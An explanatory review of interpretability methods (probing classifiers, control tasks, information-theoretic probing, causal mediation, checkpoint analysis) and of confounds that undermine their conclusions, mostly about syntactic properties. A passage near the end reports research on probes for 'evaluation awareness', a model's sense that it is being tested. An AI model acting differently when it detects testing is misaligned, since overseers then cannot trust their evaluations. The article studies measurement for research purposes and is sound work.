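# Probing, causal intervention and checkpoint analysis: how researchers study what language models learn, and how far the results can be trusted

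## What do probing, causal intervention and checkpoint analysis each measure?

Probing, causal intervention and checkpoint analysis are ways to study what a language model has learned by examining the numbers it computes as well as the text it produces. They belong to interpretability, the part of AI research that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs. In probing, researchers train a small classifier to read a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, from the model's internal state. In causal intervention, they change that state while the model is running and see whether the output changes. In checkpoint analysis, they repeat a measurement on copies of the model saved at different points in training to find out when something appeared. Researchers often summarize results from any of these methods as "the model has learned X", but the meaning of that claim depends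 on the method used.

### From text to logits

A typical language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. For example, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics" (Millière, 2024, *Language Models as Models of Language*). Nobody programs grammar into the model, and its predictions are no better than chance at the start of training. In each training step, the training procedure compares the model's predictions with the tokens that actually followed, then adjusts the model's weights, its learned parameters, to make the same errors slightly smaller next time. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one step. Much of the research on checkpoints uses Pythia, a family of fairly small open models whose developers published checkpoints from the whole of training,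 up to step 143,000.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model the vector has 2,048 numbers and passes through 16 layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text (earlier ones only, in a model that predicts the next token), and a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, transforms what is at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write out the arithmetic, which comes to this if one leaves aside a rescaling step:

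stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream at any depth is the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. An activation is the vector the network computes at a given layer and position for a given input. Activations differ from one sentence to the next, unlike weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

After its last layer, a language model uses the final activation, a vector *h*, to score every token in its vocabulary. Each token has its own row of weights, *w*, in the unembedding matrix. The model multiplies each number in *h* by the matching number in *w* and adds up the products. The sum, *h · w*, is the token's logit, or raw score. A final function converts all the logits into probabilities. To see which of two tokens the model scores higher, and by how much, researchers often subtract one logit from the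 other.

### One sentence, three claims

A verb agrees with the head noun of its subject, so "The author near the senators" should be followed by "is", and "The authors near the senators" by "are". Linguists call the distracting noun next to the verb, here "senators", an attractor. A model that has learned only which words tend to appear next to each other will get this wrong. Millière recounts that in 2016 Linzen and colleagues tested an LSTM, an older type of network that reads one word at a time, and found that it did much worse than chance when four attractors came between the head noun and the verb. A few years later BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanked-out words, was near perfect on the same task.

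Subject-verb agreement is a convenient test case because transformers are known to handle it, number has only two values, and the right answer is known. The task also requires the model to move information between positions. The model chooses the verb at the position of "senators", but the number it needs belongs to a word three tokens earlier. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao (2023) found that BERT's encoding of subject number starts at the subject's position and is at the verb's position by the final layer.

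A researcher could make three different claims about a model and this sentence:

- Number is decodable at layer 8. A probe trained on layer-8 activations from many sentences can tell singular subjects from plural ones in sentences it has not seen.
- The model uses that information to choose the verb. If someone changes it, the choice between "is" and "are" changes too.
- The model acquired the ability at around step 2,000.

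Probing measures how accurately a probe can decode information from a model's internal activations. Causal intervention measures how the model's output changes when part of its computation is altered. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives a clear example, using a tiny two-layer transformer trained on artificial agreement sentences, which chose the right verb more than 99% of the time. Blocking the single attention link from the verb back to the subject in the second layer reduced accuracy to about chance in three of four training runs. The fourth run used both layers for the task and failed only when the link was blocked in both. Checkpoint analysis measures how a model changes during training by testing saved copies of it from different steps. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026)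 tested ten published training runs of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model. No run reached 2% accuracy through step 512, but the median was 96.9% by step 2,000.

None of the three claims follows from another, and it is worth going through the gaps one at a time.

A probe can decode information that the model no longer uses. Suppose attention copies the grammatical number of "author" forward in layer 4, and no later layer reads from the position of "author" again. Unless some layer happens to overwrite the number, it will still be at that position in layer 12. A probe can then decode it there almost perfectly, but erasing it doesn't change any verb the model predicts. BERT comes close to this. In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) could decode a noun's number at the noun's own position in all twelve layers, but erasing it there hurt agreement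 only up to layer 8.

A model can use information that a probe fails to decode. For example, a model might store grammatical number in two units, each either positive or negative, with matching signs for singular and opposite signs for plural. No straight line separates the singular cases from the plural ones, so a linear probe ends up near chance if all four combinations are equally common. The model's next MLP can still separate them because it is nonlinear. Lasri and colleagues point out that information must be extractable somehow if the model is to use it, but the probe trained in a given study is only one of many ways to extract it.

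A probe can decode a property before the model has learned to use it. At step 0, a model's weights are random, but each word still has its own distinct vector. A probe that has seen the vector for "senators" labelled plural a few hundred times will also label it plural in new sentences, even though the model still picks verbs at random.

A model can learn to pass an agreement test without using subject number, and without a probe being able to decode it. Suppose a model starts passing at step 2,000, but both nouns in every test sentence have the same number, as in "The author near the senator". The model can pass by copying the number of the nearest noun, so the rise in its score may have had nothing to do with subjects. A probe for subject number at the final position might find nothing once the two nouns differ in number.

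An intervention on a finished model can show what the model uses now, but not when it learned to use it. Suppose an intervention shows that one attention head (one of several attention units working side by side in a layer) carries grammatical number to the verb. That head might have taken over late in training, long after the model could do the task by other means. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, Yao and colleagues found two heads controlling agreement early in training and a different one later, with little change in behaviour.

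### Where the methods came from

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces probing to work from 2015, in which researchers trained classifiers on fixed word vectors to see which grammatical and semantic properties they could recover. The linear version and much of the vocabulary owe a lot to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), a study of image recognition. Alain and Bengio trained a classifier of the form softmax(*Wh* + *b*) to predict an image's label from the activation *h* at a layer, without changing the network. They compared their probes to thermometers placed throughout a system. In ResNet-50, a deep image network, the probe's error fell almost continuously from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 near the output.

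Alain and Bengio explained that result by arguing that probes measure how easily a linear classifier can extract information. A layer cannot add information about the image that the previous layer lacked, but it can make that information easier to extract. The same applies to language. The input word "author" already fully specifies its number, so if a probe does better at layer 8 than at layer 1, the model has put that information into a more accessible form or moved it to the position under study. Alain and Bengio also probed a network for handwritten digits before any training, and the random layers alone cut the error from 8% to 2%. Probe results on a trained network therefore need to be compared with a baseline such as the untrained network, rather than with zero.

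Language researchers used much the same method, which they called diagnostic classifiers. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, applied it to agreement in an LSTM. Classifiers recovered number from the upper layer's hidden state with an average accuracy of 0.90 on sentences where the model went on to choose the right verb, and 0.62 where it chose the wrong one. The researchers then shifted the activations slightly just after the subject, so that the classifier's prediction moved toward the correct number. The model's accuracy on a standard agreement test rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. This is good evidence that the information the classifier found can influence the verb, but weaker evidence about how the LSTM normally works, because the correction used the right answer, which the model does not have.

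Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied causes more systematically in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They objected to probes because a representation might contain information by coincidence, without the model ever using it. They borrowed a framework from statistics, where the standard example is a drug that gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects the illness. The drug therefore affects the illness both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In a language model, a neuron or an attention head can be the intermediate step, as the aspirin is in this example.

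They studied gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. That change is the total effect of swapping the word. To measure the indirect effect through one component, they kept "nurse" in the input and set only that component to the value it would have had for "man". To measure the direct effect, they changed the word to "man" and held the component at its value for "nurse". Researchers can run a model on the same sentence repeatedly under any condition, whereas a clinical trial can never give the same patient both treatments. In the small version of GPT-2, intervening on ten attention heads was enough to match the effect of intervening on all 144.

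Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, applied the approach to subject-verb agreement. They found that models relied on one of two distinct mechanisms, depending on the structure of the sentence. A model can therefore use grammatical number in two sentences but process it differently in each. Activation patching, the procedure behind most later work, also transplants a value from one run into another.

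Research on training over time also began with images. *SVCCA* (2017) introduced a measure of similarity between two sets of activations and used it to compare a layer partway through training with the same layer at the end. Saphra and Lopez (2018), in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*, then presented what they called the first study of learning dynamics in neural language models. They trained a two-layer LSTM on Wikipedia for 50 passes through the data. After each pass, they compared its activations with those of separate networks trained to predict parts of speech, semantic categories or the topic of the article. The LSTM learned part-of-speech information early, while topic information took the longest to stabilize.

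They also tried diagnostic classifiers on the same model, and the scores stayed fairly flat while the model's accuracy and activations changed a great deal. They concluded that such classifiers are "ineffective for understanding learning dynamics". The field has not accepted this conclusion. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) lists probing across training among the main methods for studying how a model's mechanisms form. But their result shows why the choice of measurement matters. Checkpoint analysis repeats an existing measurement during training, whether a test score, a probe or an intervention, so any flaw in that measurement also affects the timeline.

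### Validity and confounds

A measurement is valid for a claim if it supports that claim. An accurate measurement can still be invalid. For example, a probe accuracy of 0.95 can be correct without being evidence that the model uses the information the probe predicts. A confound is another cause that would have produced the same measurement even if the claim were false.

A probe's accuracy can come from cues in the vocabulary rather than from syntax. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) includes an agreement task built from the corpus that Linzen and colleagues assembled. Always guessing the more common verb form scores 0.669 on this task, and a lexical baseline, which uses cues in the words, scores 0.847. A probe score of 0.85 on such data, reported without a baseline, would therefore be almost no evidence about syntax.

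An intervention can damage more than its target. If erasing grammatical number from an activation also removes other information the model needs, agreement will suffer whether or not the model was using number. Lasri and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they removed random directions instead. They also erased from nouns the directions they had learned from verbs. This did little harm, so the damage was at least not indiscriminate.

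Estimates of when a model learns something also have confounds, and some come from scoring. At steps 256 and 512, the models that Yao and colleagues tested always favoured the singular verb. These models scored under 2% because a pair of sentences counted as correct only if the model got both the singular and the plural version right. If each sentence had been scored separately, the same models would have been right half the time, and more often on a test with mostly singular subjects.

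The unembedding matrix is a less obvious source of trouble, because it also changes during training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, gave "The keys to the cabinet" to the one-billion-parameter Pythia model at step 1,000. The model scored "is" above "are", as if it had not yet learned subject-verb agreement. But when they multiplied the same activation by the unembedding matrix from the end of training, "are" scored higher.

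## What does a high probe score establish?

A high probe score shows that a classifier can predict some labels from a model's activations, on new examples of the same kind as the ones it trained on. Researchers usually want to conclude more than that. They want to say that the model has worked the property out, and that the probe responds to that property. The score can mislead them on both counts. A flexible probe can learn the task from its own training labels with little help from the model, and a probe can pick up some other property that tends to come along with the one in its labels. (Whether the model uses the information is a separate question, which no probe score answers.)

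### Training a probe

Take subject number. The researcher runs a few thousand sentences through the model without changing its weights, and saves the activation *h* at one layer and one position for each sentence. Each activation gets a label, 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one. A linear probe then computes a score:

*s* = *w · h* + *b*

Here *w* holds the probe's weights and *b* is a constant. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)), turns the score into a probability that the subject is plural. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to make this total as small as possible:

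−Σ log *p*(correct label) + λ‖*w*‖²

The first part of the training loss is large when the probe gives the correct labels a low probability. The second part, regularisation, penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit chance patterns in the training sentences. With more than two classes, the probe has a row of weights for each class, which gives the softmax formula that Alain and Bengio used on images. Finally, the researcher measures accuracy on sentences the probe did not train on.

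Some linear probes are even simpler. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, average the activations of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately and use the difference between the two averages as *w*. A probe this simple has little capacity to learn anything complicated.

Researchers must choose which layer to probe. They often try many, and if they report the best layer's score on the same data they used to pick it, the score will be too high. When the property belongs to a whole text, they must also choose how to represent the text as one vector. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, averages the activations of all the tokens (mean pooling), while Li and Kim use the activation at the closing punctuation mark. Li and Kim first subtract the average activation for that mark, so that the probe can't raise its score by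 telling full stops from question marks.

The score also depends on how the researcher splits the data into training and test sets. If the same nouns appear in both sets, a probe for grammatical number can do well by memorising nouns. Reworded copies of a text can cause the same problem, so Klein kept each restaurant review in the same set as its rewritten versions. The researcher also chooses the strength of regularisation, and Klein tried values spanning a factor of 10,000.

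### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They worked with ELMo, a 2018 language model built from LSTMs that read the text in both directions. One of their tasks was part-of-speech tagging, with 45 tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it for every occurrence of that word. For example, "cabinet" might be tagged as a verb everywhere, and "near" as a plural noun. Because the tags are random, knowing English doesn't help, and the probe has to identify each word from its activation and memorise its tag.

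Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Suppose there are only two tags and the test set has 1,000 tokens, 960 of which are words that also occurred in training. A probe that memorized the tag of every training word would get those 960 right on the control task and guess about half of the other 40 correctly, so the highest accuracy to expect on that task is 98%. If two probes both score 97% on the real task, but one scores 70% on the control task and the other 95%, their selectivities are 27 points and 2 points. The second probe's 97% is weak evidence about the model, because that probe does nearly as well on labels that have nothing to do with language.

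Hewitt and Liang found both kinds. Their second task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control version gave each word a randomly chosen rule, which was to attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. For this task, they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which compares two activations using one weight matrix. The MLP probes had hidden layers of 1,000 units. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

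| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependency | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On tagging, the MLPs were a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe but more than 20 points less selective. On dependencies, one of them scored higher on the control task than on the real task. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, made the tagging MLPs slightly less selective. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 worked much better. The one-layer MLP was still 97.2% accurate on tagging, and its selectivity rose to 16.6.

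The less selective MLP probe often tagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, though the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe had learned separate cues for plurals and proper nouns and combined them into a category that the model itself might not represent. The linear probe made this mistake much less often.

Control tasks suit properties of words, but Belinkov points out that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Researchers have since adapted the idea to account for shortcuts a probe could exploit in their own setting. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed. Success is more common at early positions, so a probe could score well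 just by recognising the position. One of the controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

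In artificial tasks, the check can separate real probes from control probes almost perfectly. *Refit the Probe* (2026) probes small networks trained on tasks such as parity (whether a running count is odd or even). Control probes with shuffled labels scored within 0.2 percentage points of 50%, while probes with the real labels scored at least 99.97%.

A deeper problem is that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe could learn a random task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested this by repeating the control task on a model with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially with all three probing methods. If the assumption were right, accuracy should have stayed about the same. In Hewitt and Liang's own results, the same linear probe also had a control accuracy of 71.2% on ELMo's first layer but 65.2% on its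 second. Selectivity therefore depends partly on how easily the probe can tell words apart at a given layer, so it is safest to compare probes on the same activations.

### What an untrained network scores

An alternative is to probe an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018) did this with LSTMs in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. According to Hewitt and Liang, part-of-speech probes were almost as accurate on the untrained LSTMs as on trained ones. The trained networks did clearly better only when the probes had less training data.

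Hewitt and Liang ran the same check by feeding ELMo's word vectors into an LSTM with random weights. A linear probe on that network tagged parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. The probe was therefore nearly as accurate without any trained layers above the word vectors, and by this measure ELMo's second layer added almost nothing over the random network.

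Selectivity separates the random network (20.6) from ELMo's second layer (31.4) more clearly. Hewitt and Liang interpret this to mean that probes on the random network relied on recognising words, which was harder in the second layer, so a probe there had to use something closer to part of speech. This is plausible, though selectivity can't confirm it directly. The random network is a more useful baseline on tasks that need context, such as predicting dependencies, where the bilinear probe scored 79.9% on the random network, 84.5% on ELMo's second layer and 89.7% on its first.

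### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued that the whole worry about probes learning the task rests on a confusion. They treated probing as a way to estimate mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*T*; *R*) = *H*(*T*) − *H*(*T* | *R*)

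Here *T* is the property, such as a part of speech, *R* is the activation, and *H* is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. A probe's average loss can never be lower than *H*(*T* | *R*), the uncertainty about *T* that remains once *R* is known, so it gives a lower bound on the information *R* carries about *T*. A better probe gives a tighter bound, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can train, however complex.

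The same framework has an awkward implication that, under one assumption, a perfect probe would measure a fact about English and nothing about the network. Processing can't add information, as Alain and Bengio had noted of layers, so the activations contain no more information about syntax than the sentence does. They also contain no less, provided that the network never gives two different inputs the same vectors, because someone could then in principle recover the sentence from the activations and work out the syntax from there. This assumption is mild because the vectors have so many possible values. The argument doesn't depend on training, so it also applies to a network with random weights.

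Pimentel and colleagues compared multilingual BERT with a baseline, fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For English, uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with the fastText vector and to 0.23 with BERT's activation, a gain of 0.16 bits from context. BERT did better than fastText on parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. On dependency labels it did better in all eleven, by at most about 12% of the total uncertainty.

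In Turkish, the estimate for BERT was 0.13 bits worse than the one for fastText. This is impossible under the theory, because the activation determines the word and so contains everything in the word's fixed vector. But real probes learn from limited data, and 38,000 training tokens were not enough for the probe to recover the word's identity from BERT's activations. Pimentel and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needed a proper definition of how easy information is to extract.

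Voita and Titov (2020) had proposed one a month earlier, in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. In their setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations predict the labels in some simple way, a probe can help her compress the labels. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to get it to him.

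Their online code deals with this by having both of them train the same probe as the labels arrive. Alice sends a first block of *t*₁ labels without compression, which takes log₂ *K* bits per label if there are *K* classes. Both then train a probe on that block and use its predictions to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, encode the following block, and carry on until the data run out. The total length is

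*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ(block *i* + 1 | its activations)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first *i* blocks gives to the correct labels. Suppose there are two classes and 400 labels, in blocks of 100, 100 and 200. The first block costs 100 bits. If the probe gives each correct label a probability of 0.9 in the second block and 0.99 in the third, those blocks cost 15 and 3 bits, for a total of 118. If the pattern is harder to learn and the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.8, they cost 74 and 64 bits, for a total of 238. Both probes might end up equally accurate after enough training, but the code charges the second one for getting there slowly.

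Voita and Titov tried this on Hewitt and Liang's tagging task, using the unselective MLP with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, accuracy differed fairly little between real tags (97.5%) and random ones (91.9%), but the online codelength was 96 kilobits for real tags and 515 for random ones. At layer 0, where the vectors contain no context, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), because a word's identity determines its random tag but not always its part of speech. Even there, the real tags had the shorter code, at 173 kilobits against 302. They also had the shorter code under a second method, which explicitly includes the probe's weights in the codelength. Codelength was also stable across ten probe designs, which makes the choice of probe somewhat less arbitrary.

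### Simple or complex probes?

These results don't settle whether to use simple or complex probes. Researchers who favour simple probes worry that a complex one will do the computation itself, leading them to credit the model with it. Those who favour complex probes reply that a simple one will miss whatever the model stores in a nonlinear form, such as grammatical number encoded by whether two units have the same sign.

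Pimentel and colleagues object to choosing probes by their selectivity. The best strategy on a control task is to purely memorise, so this criterion favours probes that are bad at memorising. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also draw the opposite conclusion from the "Environmental Systems" mistakes. Because the MLP was more accurate overall, they think the way to fix its errors is to use an even better probe.

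Hewitt and Liang's results give some support to both simple and more flexible probes. A linear probe was enough for tagging. For dependencies, the best probe was an MLP even after tuning for selectivity, scoring 92.8% against the bilinear probe's 91.0%. Hewitt and Liang concluded that a bilinear probe can't extract some information about syntax. But a more flexible probe doesn't always score higher. In one set of transformers in *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored 0.560 at the second layer and an MLP scored 0.525.

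The two sides are mostly answering different questions. If the question is whether the information is present, Pimentel and colleagues are right that researchers should use the best probe, but the answer is already known from their own theorem. Most people who train probes want to know whether the network has made a property easy to extract. A linear probe or a codelength is better evidence of that, as long as there is an untrained network to compare it with. Because a linear probe can fail even when the information is present, it is sensible to try a stronger one before concluding that a model lacks it. Belinkov describes a later proposal by Pimentel and others to report accuracy across a range of probe complexities, so that readers need not rely on one researcher's choice. He also notes that control tasks and the alternative baseline proposed by Pimentel and colleagues turned out to be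 almost equivalent, in theory and in practice.

### When the probe reads something else

Random labels reveal whether a probe memorises, but not whether it reads the wrong property. A probe for subject number, for example, could read the number of the noun nearest the verb, which usually matches the subject's in ordinary text, and still have excellent selectivity. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation genuinely encodes the target property.

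Klein calls such a property a nuisance, and shows with a small example why accuracy can't detect it. Suppose the target *T* and the nuisance *N* are each 0 or 1. One probe's score is *T*, and another's is *T* + α*N*, where α is between 0 and 1. If α is 0.6, the second probe gives negative cases a score of 0 or 0.6 and positive cases 1 or 1.6. Every positive case still outranks every negative one, so both probes have an AUROC of exactly 1. But changing *N* while holding *T* fixed changes only the second probe's score.

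When the two properties are correlated, a probe can rely much more on the nuisance and still score well. Suppose *N* matches *T* in 90% of cases. If α is greater than 1, the probe misranks a pair only when the positive case lacks the nuisance and the negative case has it. This happens in 1% of pairs (0.1 × 0.1), so AUROC is still 0.99. A probe that reads only the nuisance has an AUROC of 0.90.

To see how often this happens, Klein trained 70 ordinary linear probes in each of four settings, on two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. The probes varied in layer, training method and regularisation. Klein edited the test texts to change only the nuisance, for instance by swapping the pronouns, gendered nouns and first name in a biography, and kept the edits that two other language models rated as clean. For restaurant reviews, Klein used existing human-written edits. Nuisance sensitivity is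 the average shift in the probe's score after such an edit, divided by the gap between the average scores of the two target classes. A value of 0 means the edits have no net effect, and a value of 1 means they move the score as far as changing the target would.

The probes in the table were trained on data in which target and nuisance matched 90% of the time. The table gives the range of sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to that of the best probe.

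| Target | Nuisance | Best AUROC (Qwen, Gemma) | Sensitivity, Qwen2.5-7B | Sensitivity, Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of the service, restaurant reviews | Opinion of the food | 0.966, 0.979 | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse, biographies | Gender | 0.998, 0.998 | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Negative opinion, Amazon reviews | Negation words | 0.992, 0.994 | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |
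| Negative opinion, Amazon reviews | First-person words | 0.993, 0.994 | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |

In the biographies, 65 of the 70 probes on Qwen had equivalent, near-maximum AUROC, but some were more than four times as sensitive to gender as others. In the restaurant reviews, rewriting what a customer said about the food moved some "service" scores most of the way to the opposite verdict. Choosing the most accurate probe doesn't protect against this sensitivity, because accuracy and sensitivity were positively correlated in some settings and negatively correlated in others.

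The cause was mainly the probe's training data. When Klein trained on data where target and nuisance matched half the time, so that they were uncorrelated, the net shift fell to 0.08 or less for near-best probes on biographies and both kinds of Amazon review. It fell less on restaurant reviews. Near-best probes on Qwen still had sensitivities of up to 0.28, and individual scores often moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average.

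The two Amazon settings provide a test of this explanation. In natural reviews, negation appears in 64% of negative reviews and 30% of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both. If probes picked up associations from the language model, they should rely more on negation than on first-person words. But once Klein had built the same correlation into the training data, probes relied on first-person words at least as much as on negation.

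When researchers can't decorrelate their data, they can change how they select probes. Klein scored each candidate only on cases where the target and the nuisance disagree, and added candidates with the nuisance direction projected out. Selecting by this score cut sensitivity to gender on Qwen from 0.22 to 0.03 and lowered AUROC by an average of 0.002. For the restaurant reviews, sensitivity fell only from 0.69 to 0.34.

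The exact numbers are somewhat uncertain. Two other language models judged that between 12% and 22% of the accepted negation edits had changed the opinion or a fact, or had broken the text. All the probes were linear, and these methods can only detect nuisances that researchers specify.

### Moving the probe to new data

Researchers can also catch a probe relying on the wrong feature by testing it on data where that feature has probably changed, without having to guess what the feature is.

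Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, trained probes to predict how well an essay's writer knew the language. They used nine collections of learners' essays in seven languages, graded on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They measured agreement with the grades by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance, and counts large errors more heavily than small ones. The average over all probes and models was 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same mix of collections. It fell 35%, to 0.379, when they held out a whole collection for testing.

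A baseline that used only essay length, sentence length and word length also fell, from 0.446 to 0.336. The probes' average lead over it shrank from 0.141 to 0.043, so most of the activations' apparent contribution disappeared. Neither nonlinear probes nor larger models beat the best score on held-out collections, 0.520, which came from linear regression on a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of each collection, such as its topics and its language. That probably explains most of the probes' failure on this test, but the proficiency grades are also not fully comparable. In one collection, they came from the course the student was attending, and in another from paired comparisons by 37 judges. Even a probe that had found real proficiency would therefore lose some accuracy on this test, and the failure can't show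 that the models have no general representation of proficiency.

A probe can also fail because it changes with the wording of the prompts used to build it. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) studied probes for evaluation awareness, a model's sense that someone is testing it. To build one, researchers average the model's activations on prompts that announce a test and subtract the average on prompts that look like ordinary use. They then score the resulting direction on other texts and compare the scores across models. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models score higher or lower.

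Noël wrote six ways to announce a test and six ways to suggest ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. In four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the correlation between score and the logarithm of size ran from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the pair. It was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15, so Noël could have reproduced either earlier finding by choosing a different pair. A correlation over four models is fragile, but the slopes for each pair stayed consistent when Noël split the scoring items in half, and both signs appeared again in two other model families. The directions also differed between pairs. Two directions built from the same pair of prompts with different task items had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 (1 means identical), while directions from different pairs averaged 0.37.

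The texts used for scoring were also a problem, because a classifier that only counted words, without any language model, could tell the "testing" texts from the "deployment" ones with an AUROC of 0.993. Noël then applied one of the earlier studies' methods after randomly swapping the labels within pairs of prompts, so that the resulting direction was meaningless. Such directions still reached between 70% and 116% of the published scores. These results show that scores from a single pair of prompts are no basis for comparing models. Noël estimates that a comparison needs about nine pairs, on a generous assumption about how much the models really differ. The results don't show that models can't tell when they are being tested, and Noël doesn't claim they do.

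Li and Kim's grammaticality probes did much better. Such probes might only be separating likely sentences from unlikely ones, because ungrammatical sentences are usually unlikely. Li and Kim tested 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. They first fitted each probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a syntax textbook, then tested it on 67 sets of sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark in which each set targets one grammatical contrast. A probe passed on a set if it beat probes fitted to shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 points. The pass rate ranged from 13.4% for the smallest Pythia model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

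They then fitted new probes on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of their data and ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth. A probe that relied on probability would have learned to treat improbable sentences as grammatical and done badly on normal sentences. The largest average drop in any model was 3.19 points, and some models improved. The probes therefore passed a harder test than removing the correlation, although those for the smallest models were the least reliable.

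Other checks tested whether the probes were detecting something other than grammaticality. Probes fitted at the word just before the error could not tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, as expected, since the error had not yet appeared. Probes fitted on plausible sentences lost only about a point on average when tested on implausible ones. Some overlap with general acceptability remained. Grammaticality probes passed 11.2% of tests for properties such as plausibility and truth, compared with 55.9% of tests on other grammatical contrasts. Removing the direction associated with those other properties made little difference to the grammaticality results.

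These probes were far less accurate than the ones Klein tested. Even in the five models with the strongest results, successful probes on English averaged about 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. But a probe for surgeons and nurses can have an AUROC of 0.998 and still respond to gender, while a grammaticality probe with a mediocre score holds up when its most likely confound favors the wrong answer. In their hardest test, Li and Kim fit probes on English and applied them to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. The pass rate barely fell in the Llama models but fell sharply in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, so the probes in those two models detect something at least partly specific to English.

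## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

A model can encode information that it has no use for. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on tasks where a chosen property could not help, then probed for that property. The main task was natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They took MultiNLI, a standard dataset for this task, and kept only the pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense. Because tense never varied, it could not help a model choose an answer. For comparison, they trained other models on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They also built datasets with only singular subjects or only singular objects.

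The probes did about equally well with both kinds of training data. In one LSTM, they recovered tense with 82.8% accuracy when the model had been trained on past-tense pairs and 82.9% when it had been trained on ordinary ones, where guessing would score 50%. The gaps for subject and object number were also under one percentage point. Much of this information came from the word vectors, which the researchers took from an earlier model trained on other text. When they started from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63% but was still nearly the same for both kinds of data.

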